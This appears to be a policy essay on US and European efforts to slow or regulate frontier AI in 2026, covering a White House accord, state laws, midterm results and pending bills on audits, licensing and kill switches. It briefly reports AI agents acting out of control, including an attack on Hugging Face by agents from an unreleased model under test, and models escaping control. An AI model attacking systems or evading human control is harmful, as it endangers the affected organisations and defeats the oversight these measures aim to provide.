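1. Controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
2. A team inside the company to check that the controls work.
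3. An independent outside auditor to check the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to oversee the team and the auditor.

Signing was voluntary, and the one-page text only suggests that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Biden obtained voluntary safety promises from leading AI companies in 2023. Trump has described the new promises as "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

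Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (Trump has told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the name does not refer to AI beyond human ability.) Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted that, as of early October, nothing the White House had released gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. In mid-October the task force adopted its charter and asked the president's science council to study cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

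On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January each is to have minimum standards for its controls, and will "aim to" have its board committee meet. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord, which is still nonbinding. The deadlines make it easier to see who has broken a promise, but each company hires its own auditor and could meet every deadline while developing AI as fast as before.

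Amodei signed the accord in the same month that he asked for a slower pace of AI development, but the accord contains nothing about pace. If he raised the subject at the White House that day, his advice had no visible effect on the text.

The decisions differ most in who is able to end them:

| Decision in 2026 | What it restricts | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, September to 1 October | Training of its most capable models | OpenAI |
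| Anthropic's delay, November to January | Pretraining of its next leading model | Anthropic |
| White House accord, 29 September | Nothing about pace; companies promise controls and audits | Each company |
| Testing framework under the June order | Release, for up to 30 days | Each company, on paper |
| Export controls, 12 to 30 June | Foreigners' access to two finished models | The government |

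The export controls were the only measure that developers could not drop. They restricted who could use two models, but not how fast anyone could build better ones. Companies that agreed among themselves on a slower pace would also run a legal risk. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

### Why the administration rejects a slowdown

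Trump calls warnings about AI a hoax and blames them on "negative forces", according to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Clayton takes the risks more seriously. He has said that companies are responsible for what their agents do, and the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. But in a television interview on 30 September, he rejected a pause in AI development.

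His main argument is national security. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he argues that the United States would be unwise to back away while other countries develop the technology. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). This is a serious argument against a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one against a delay shorter than the American lead.

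Clayton also thinks that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI. Those laws mostly work by making companies pay after the harm is done, which may be enough for a faulty product but is no use after a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to sue.

Finally, he compares AI with aviation, where he says America promoted the industry and safety together. The comparison supports more regulation than he seems to want. An American manufacturer can't sell a new airliner for passenger service until the government has certified the design, even if a foreign competitor is far ahead. Under that model, an AI developer would have to satisfy a regulator before releasing each new system, which is close to what the administration has been doing informally since June.

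An AI adviser could put all of these objections to Clayton in a few minutes, but so could his staff, and he may well have heard them. His position seems to rest on a judgement about what China would do, which neither an adviser nor an expert can settle from Washington.

Talks with China might help. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in September and agreed that safety measures were necessary. That month, Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported that the two governments would hold regular talks. The United States also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. None of this limits development in either country, and Trump still says that nobody can slow AI down.

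Neither government could learn from an incident channel whether the other was holding back. If the talks ever produced a way to check this, Clayton's main reason for rejecting a slowdown would be much weaker, and Hassabis and Amodei would be closer to the assurance they have asked for.

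## The political record: from opinion to elections and law

The Trump administration rejects a slowdown in AI development that most Americans say they want. American majorities often don't get the policies they ask for, according to political scientists who have compared the answers to well over a thousand poll questions with what governments later did.

### How often majorities get their way

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to federal policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. Their article, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), reports that when about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. The system favours existing policy, which helps AI developers because no federal law limits how fast they work.

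In their better-known result, Gilens and Page estimated how much influence each of three groups had, after controlling for the other two. People near the top of the income scale and organised interest groups had a good deal of influence, and people on middle incomes had almost none.

Several political scientists think this overstates the power of the rich. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, point out that majorities of the two income groups wanted the same thing on about 90% of the questions. That much agreement makes it hard to tell which group the government is listening to. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulated data to argue that the method tends to underestimate the influence of ordinary citizens.

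Neither reply is enough to dismiss the 43% figure. Going by that figure, a majority in favor of caution about AI had a somewhat less than even chance of getting a federal law within four years. Polls first found such a majority in 2023, so the four years have not yet passed. The lack of a law by December 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that public opinion has no effect.

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public support for 39 policies in each American state. States where more people supported a policy were more likely to have it, yet policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. The match was better on issues that got more public attention.

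Both studies probably make governments look less responsive than they are, because pollsters seldom ask about matters that everybody considers settled. Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw (2018) followed the states over eight decades and found that policy moves towards opinion gradually, with large changes building up over many years. That pace would be good enough for most issues, but it is little help if Amodei is right that the next year or two matter most.

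### State laws survive, without their strongest clauses

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision. Senators were deciding who may regulate AI, not how fast it should develop, so the vote doesn't show that they favoured caution. Some wanted to protect state laws on child safety or on copying musicians' voices, and others objected to Washington overruling the states at all. The bias towards existing policy worked against the AI industry in this case, because existing policy allowed states to legislate.

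Trump then tried other means. In December 2025 he signed an executive order indicating that his administration would challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the order as part of an effort to ensure the United States wins the AI race, particularly against China. The White House then said it was "categorically opposed" to an AI transparency bill in Utah. Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* calls the bill fairly light, and notes that its sponsor was a Republican and that AI companies did not seem particularly worried about it.

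Other states did pass laws on frontier models, but the bills tended to lose their toughest provisions before enactment. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same author, Scott Wiener. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which contained a similar prohibition, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing its text with language taken word for word from SB 53, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. Colorado also revised key provisions of its 2024 AI law, according to *Artificial Intelligence legislative efforts increase across the US* (Djuric, 2026), although that law deals mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring.

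Illinois's law, by contrast, requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* attributes the Illinois bill to the effort to block federal action, which left a gap that states filled.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises the laws of California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Unlike voluntary accords, these laws bind developers, but a company that publishes its safety plan and reports incidents may still develop AI as fast as it likes.

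Congress passed nothing comparable before the election. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They split it up because a single bill might have had to go through eight House committees. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, and by mid-September none had reached the floor. Their bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, was waiting in another committee.

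Amodei's first essay appeared in September, along with more reports of AI agents out of control. Irwin (2026) complained in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the Senate was on its summer break until the 14th. The House had one week left before it broke for the campaign, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

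### What the midterms measured

Democrats won the midterms on 3 November 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, they will hold at least 259 House seats, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

NBC's exit poll gives the strongest evidence that AI played a part. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, a total of 56%. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites what appears to be the same question, but says it covered AI and data centres together. If so, we can't tell how much of the 56% is about AI itself. Two-thirds of voters also told NBC that AI will do society more harm than good.

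A voter can call half a dozen issues major, so the 56% does not contradict the earlier polls in which AI ranked near the bottom. In the CBS News (2026) exit poll, majorities of women, Latinos and young voters said the cost of living was crucial to their vote, whereas 23% in NBC's poll said so of AI and data centres. CBS News concluded that the election was clearly a referendum on Trump. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech policy group Chamber of Progress, told Nazzaro and Frazin that attempts to call it an AI election were "just wish-casting". In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who would like AI to have mattered, puts it fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash. That ranking seems about right, though it is a guess.

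Two political funding groups fought over AI directly. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which Anthropic and Amodei help to fund, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit gives their records:

| Group | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races still uncalled |
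| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 (59%) |

These win rates are almost no evidence of which group persuaded more voters. Leading the Future gave money to plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance should expect 42 winners (38 + 4) even if its money changes no votes. Public First's record is hard to interpret because it covers only 17 candidates. If all of them had been in even contests, ten or more would have won by luck alone about 31% of the time. Judging either group would require comparing each candidate's result with a forecast made before the money arrived, and allowing for a year in which Democrats did well almost everywhere.

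The winners may also not vote as their backers hope. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main beneficiaries of its money, wants federal guardrails. A group that backs candidates who are likely to win anyway may mostly be paying for access to them later, which helps anyone who wants to stop or weaken a bill.

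Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June, in the race that people in the industry talked about most. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, so the spending by these two groups cannot explain his loss. His defeat might still have taught other legislators that writing an AI law makes a wealthy enemy, but OpenAI's staff objected so strongly that Greg Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future. In November, Wiener, the author of California's law, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's, both won seats in Congress with help from Public First, so a legislator who looked at all three cases would not conclude that regulating AI ends a career.

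### Against a data centre, or for a slower frontier?

Voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres, though NDTV Profit counts 43 cities. Ohio alone had 21 of the 41 measures. The measures varied widely. Talking Points Memo mentions a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a ban on a type of battery storage in Kansas.

These votes are better evidence of what people want than polls, because they had consequences. But voters were deciding what someone may build nearby. In a survey reported by Talking Points Memo, opponents of local data centres most often mentioned the environment. Another 15% mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% mentioned electricity and water bills. People with any of these objections could still accept a frontier model being trained in another state.

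Some of the winners do want frontier AI development to slow down. Crowell & Moring list William Lawrence, a new Democratic representative from Michigan who called for a pause in AI development, and Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from the same state who proposes banning superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. But Lawrence built his campaign on opposition to local data centres, so his victory does not show which of the two messages his voters preferred.

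Opposition to data centres might slow frontier AI whether or not voters intend it, because training and running a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, which data centres house. If one town refuses a data centre, the developer will probably just build in the next town. A refusal by Texas would matter more. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson thinks it is only a slight exaggeration to call the whole build-out a Texas story, and the state's new governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on construction. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, two other centres of construction.

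If several such states stopped building, developers would run short of computing power and might well slow down, though nobody would have decided to develop AI more carefully. The slowdown would also be crude, because a chip shortage raises the price of every use of AI, including medical research, and a company could respond by giving its own research priority for whatever computing power it had left.

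### Four bills, one of them with a speed limit

Congress began to discuss more specific limits after the election. In the first week of December, it was considering three bills on frontier AI and an older one about shutting systems down. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three frontier AI bills, and *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes the older one.

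| Bill and main sponsors | What the government could do | Could it limit the pace of development? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Test models inside companies, block unsafe ones, cap the growth of capabilities | Yes, but mostly from 18 months after enactment |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Refuse permission to release an advanced model | Indirectly, by delaying releases |
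| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Require audits and reports, block dangerous models | Only by stopping a particular model |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Order a system to slow down or shut down after an incident | No, it covers systems already on offer |

Only the SAFE AI Act (not Senator Mark Warner's proposal of the same name) contains anything like Amodei's speed limit. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

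The delay is the bill's main weakness. If a president signed it on 1 March 2027, the pacing rules would start in about September 2028. Wiblin cites growing evidence that companies may be able to automate AI research fully as soon as 2027. In that case the rules would take effect after the acceleration they were meant to control. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but an official would first have to recognise the emergency.

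The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal control over releases into a licensing system. A company waiting for a licence could still use its unreleased model to build the next one, which is the loop that worries people who want slower development. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, though Lau and colleagues report that it would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. The original version would have let the commerce secretary suspend even the development or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Such a power can stop one dangerous project without slowing the others.

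The AI Kill Switch Act has surprising gaps. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. As described, the bill would exempt a model released last month. It also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing, so it might not cover the case that seems to have prompted it. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test with an unreleased model.

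A fifth bill, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public from it. It is the only one of the five that would stop development immediately, before the rules are decided.

### Counting the votes

A bill needs a simple majority in the House, which Democrats can supply alone from January. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster a bill, or prolong debate on it indefinitely, unless 60 senators vote to end the debate. If the president vetoes the bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

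| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31, or slightly fewer once the last races are settled |

Winning the four votes needed from the 44 Republican senators to reach 60 does not look impossible. Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably achievable, because Republican voters worry about AI nearly as much as Democratic ones and a few Republican senators, such as Josh Hawley, have pushed for action. Overriding a veto would require a quarter of the Republican senators and nearly a fifth of the Republican representatives to vote against their own president. Each Democrat who defects would raise the number of Republicans needed. One possible defector is Jimmy Panetta of California, who stresses innovation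 and competitiveness and was supported by Leading the Future's Democratic arm.

So far one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, has signed on to the SAFE AI Act. Obernolte co-wrote the original FRONTIER Act but has not signed on to the revised version. The original would have overridden state laws, while the revised version would override only those weaker than the federal rules.

Some issues related to AI can win large majorities in the Senate. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. The bill would also change federal rules on building permits, so some senators may have had little interest in data centres. Still, the vote suggests that political support is easier to win when people see the harm in their monthly bills.

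Congress can also avoid a veto by attaching measures to legislation the president badly needs, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin hopes to get more money for CAISI this way. He also sees signs that incident reporting, kill switches and whistleblower protection might win two-thirds of both chambers. He does not expect that much support for rules strong enough to slow the race, and at the present level of concern he is probably right.

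### Europe's law and Britain's missing bill

The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024. Its duties for companies that make general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 (The Framework, 2026). Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine them or order a model off the European market. These rules do not limit how fast a company in California may develop its next model or use it privately for research.

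The EU has also shown that a binding law can be loosened. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Governments and companies had argued that the rules would take effect before anyone was ready for them and would hold Europe back.

Britain is the more useful comparison because its government can pass almost any law it wants. It has no filibuster or presidential veto, and Labour has had a large majority since 2024. By the autumn of 2026, the party had not introduced a bill to carry out its manifesto promise of binding rules. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Britain's choice is an awkward precedent for the European science minister's cabinet, because a government without a leading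 frontier developer may gain little influence by regulating first and may worry about driving investment away.

### Why caution has produced so little law

Britain's case shows that veto points cannot be the whole explanation, and the American record before the midterms suggests the same. No frontier bill got far enough for a senator to filibuster it or for Trump to veto it, because the committee chairs and the Speaker, who decide what comes to a vote, did not bring one forward. The prospect of a veto may still have deterred them from spending time on a bill that Trump was sure to reject. The veto becomes a more direct obstacle in January, when Democrats take control of the legislative timetable.

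Low salience explains the years from 2023 to 2025 well, because politicians could ignore a majority that would not change its vote. Lax and Phillips's work suggests that they usually do. Low salience explains less after an election in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major issue. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, quoted by NDTV Profit, expects members of Congress to fear angering voters over AI far more than they fear the industry's money. He may be right about data centres, but a member can try to please those voters by voting for cheaper electricity without restricting recursive self-improvement.

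That is partly because "caution" is not a specific policy that Congress could enact. Each local measure put one definite proposal to voters, and nearly all of them passed. Clarity was not the only reason, since the measures also faced no filibuster and had no visible downside for most voters. In Congress, supporters of caution still have to choose between audits, licences, a limit on the speed of development and a ban. The choice has narrowed a little. Hashim and colleagues note that the three new bills all include a regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models.

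Lobbying mattered most for the details of bills. After strong opposition from industry, California and New York dropped the clauses that would have let them keep a dangerous model off the market. Companies that ask for regulation can also push to limit this power. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a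 dangerous model harder to stop than it already is.

Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's outline of 30 November is much tougher and would let the government block models that evaluators judge unsafe (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). The text the company now gives legislators will show whether its position has changed as much as its essays have. Not all opposition to AI bills comes from industry lobbying, though, since the White House fought a bill in Utah that the industry hardly seemed to mind.

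Fear of China explains officials' rejection of a pause much better than their failure to pass lighter rules. A duty to report incidents would barely reduce an American developer's lead, yet Congress had not passed one by the election. The same fear has also led House leaders of both parties to support using the defence bill to limit chip sales to China. Those limits would slow a rival, and Wiblin thinks they would strengthen the American position if the two countries ever negotiated a treaty.

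Before the midterms, Congress probably passed no law to slow AI development mainly because voters gave the issue low priority and party leaders did not want a law. If a bill had advanced, lobbying and concerns about China would have shaped its contents. From January, the most likely obstacle to such a law is Trump's veto.

### Incidents or voters?

Wiblin has a rival explanation for what finally moved Congress. He thinks nothing did more to build support there than the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said that AI could "kill us all in a decade".

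One strength of the argument is that polls had shown a majority for caution for three years, and opinion that barely changes cannot explain a sudden burst of activity. Legislators also cite incidents. Two representatives pointed to Hugging Face when they announced a bill on rogue AI agents in September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) mentions rogue agents and expert warnings, and adds that he had been hearing about a threat to humankind for years. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer gives incidents and expert warnings as reasons for urgency, while Jacobs mentions escaping models and the public's concern.

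Obernolte and Trahan published the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act in June, more than a month before the attack. The AI Kill Switch Act appeared only two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so its sponsors had probably begun writing it earlier. The incident also did not get a bill to the floor. The FRONTIER Act had five co-sponsors when Obernolte introduced it on 23 July and 11 by mid-November, in a House of 435 members.

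The bills became tougher only after the election. On 19 November, 16 days after the vote, Trahan published a summary that dropped her plan to override strong state laws, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their outline the same day. This timing is consistent with legislators taking up the issue because of the incidents and becoming stricter because of the election. But Amodei's first essay, OpenAI's pause in training and the White House accord also came between July and November, and any of them could have made strict rules seem more respectable. Sponsors' press releases are also poor evidence of their motives, since a legislator would rather cite a machine's attack on a company than admit to fear of losing a seat.

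Records of co-sponsors would be enough for a rough test of the two explanations. If incidents persuaded members that AI is dangerous, those in safe seats should have co-sponsored bills about as often as those in close ones. If members were acting out of fear of voters, those who had just won narrowly should have signed on first, and mostly after 3 November.

The two explanations also overlap, because an incident can affect politics through public opinion. When a swarm of AI agents attacks a well-known company, people hear about it in the same week and know that others have heard too. Kuran's reluctant citizens lacked that shared knowledge. The bus driver in Ohio might then speak up at work because coworkers are already talking about the attack.

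Wiblin expects that only another shock, at least as large as the last, will change Trump's mind or produce the votes to override him. Congress would then act within days or weeks, though many members know little about AI and the public may want to punish the companies more than to make them careful. He wants people to draft good legislation now, while there is time to think. Both routes would face their hardest test then, when voters and ministers would be asking their AI advisers what had happened and what to do.
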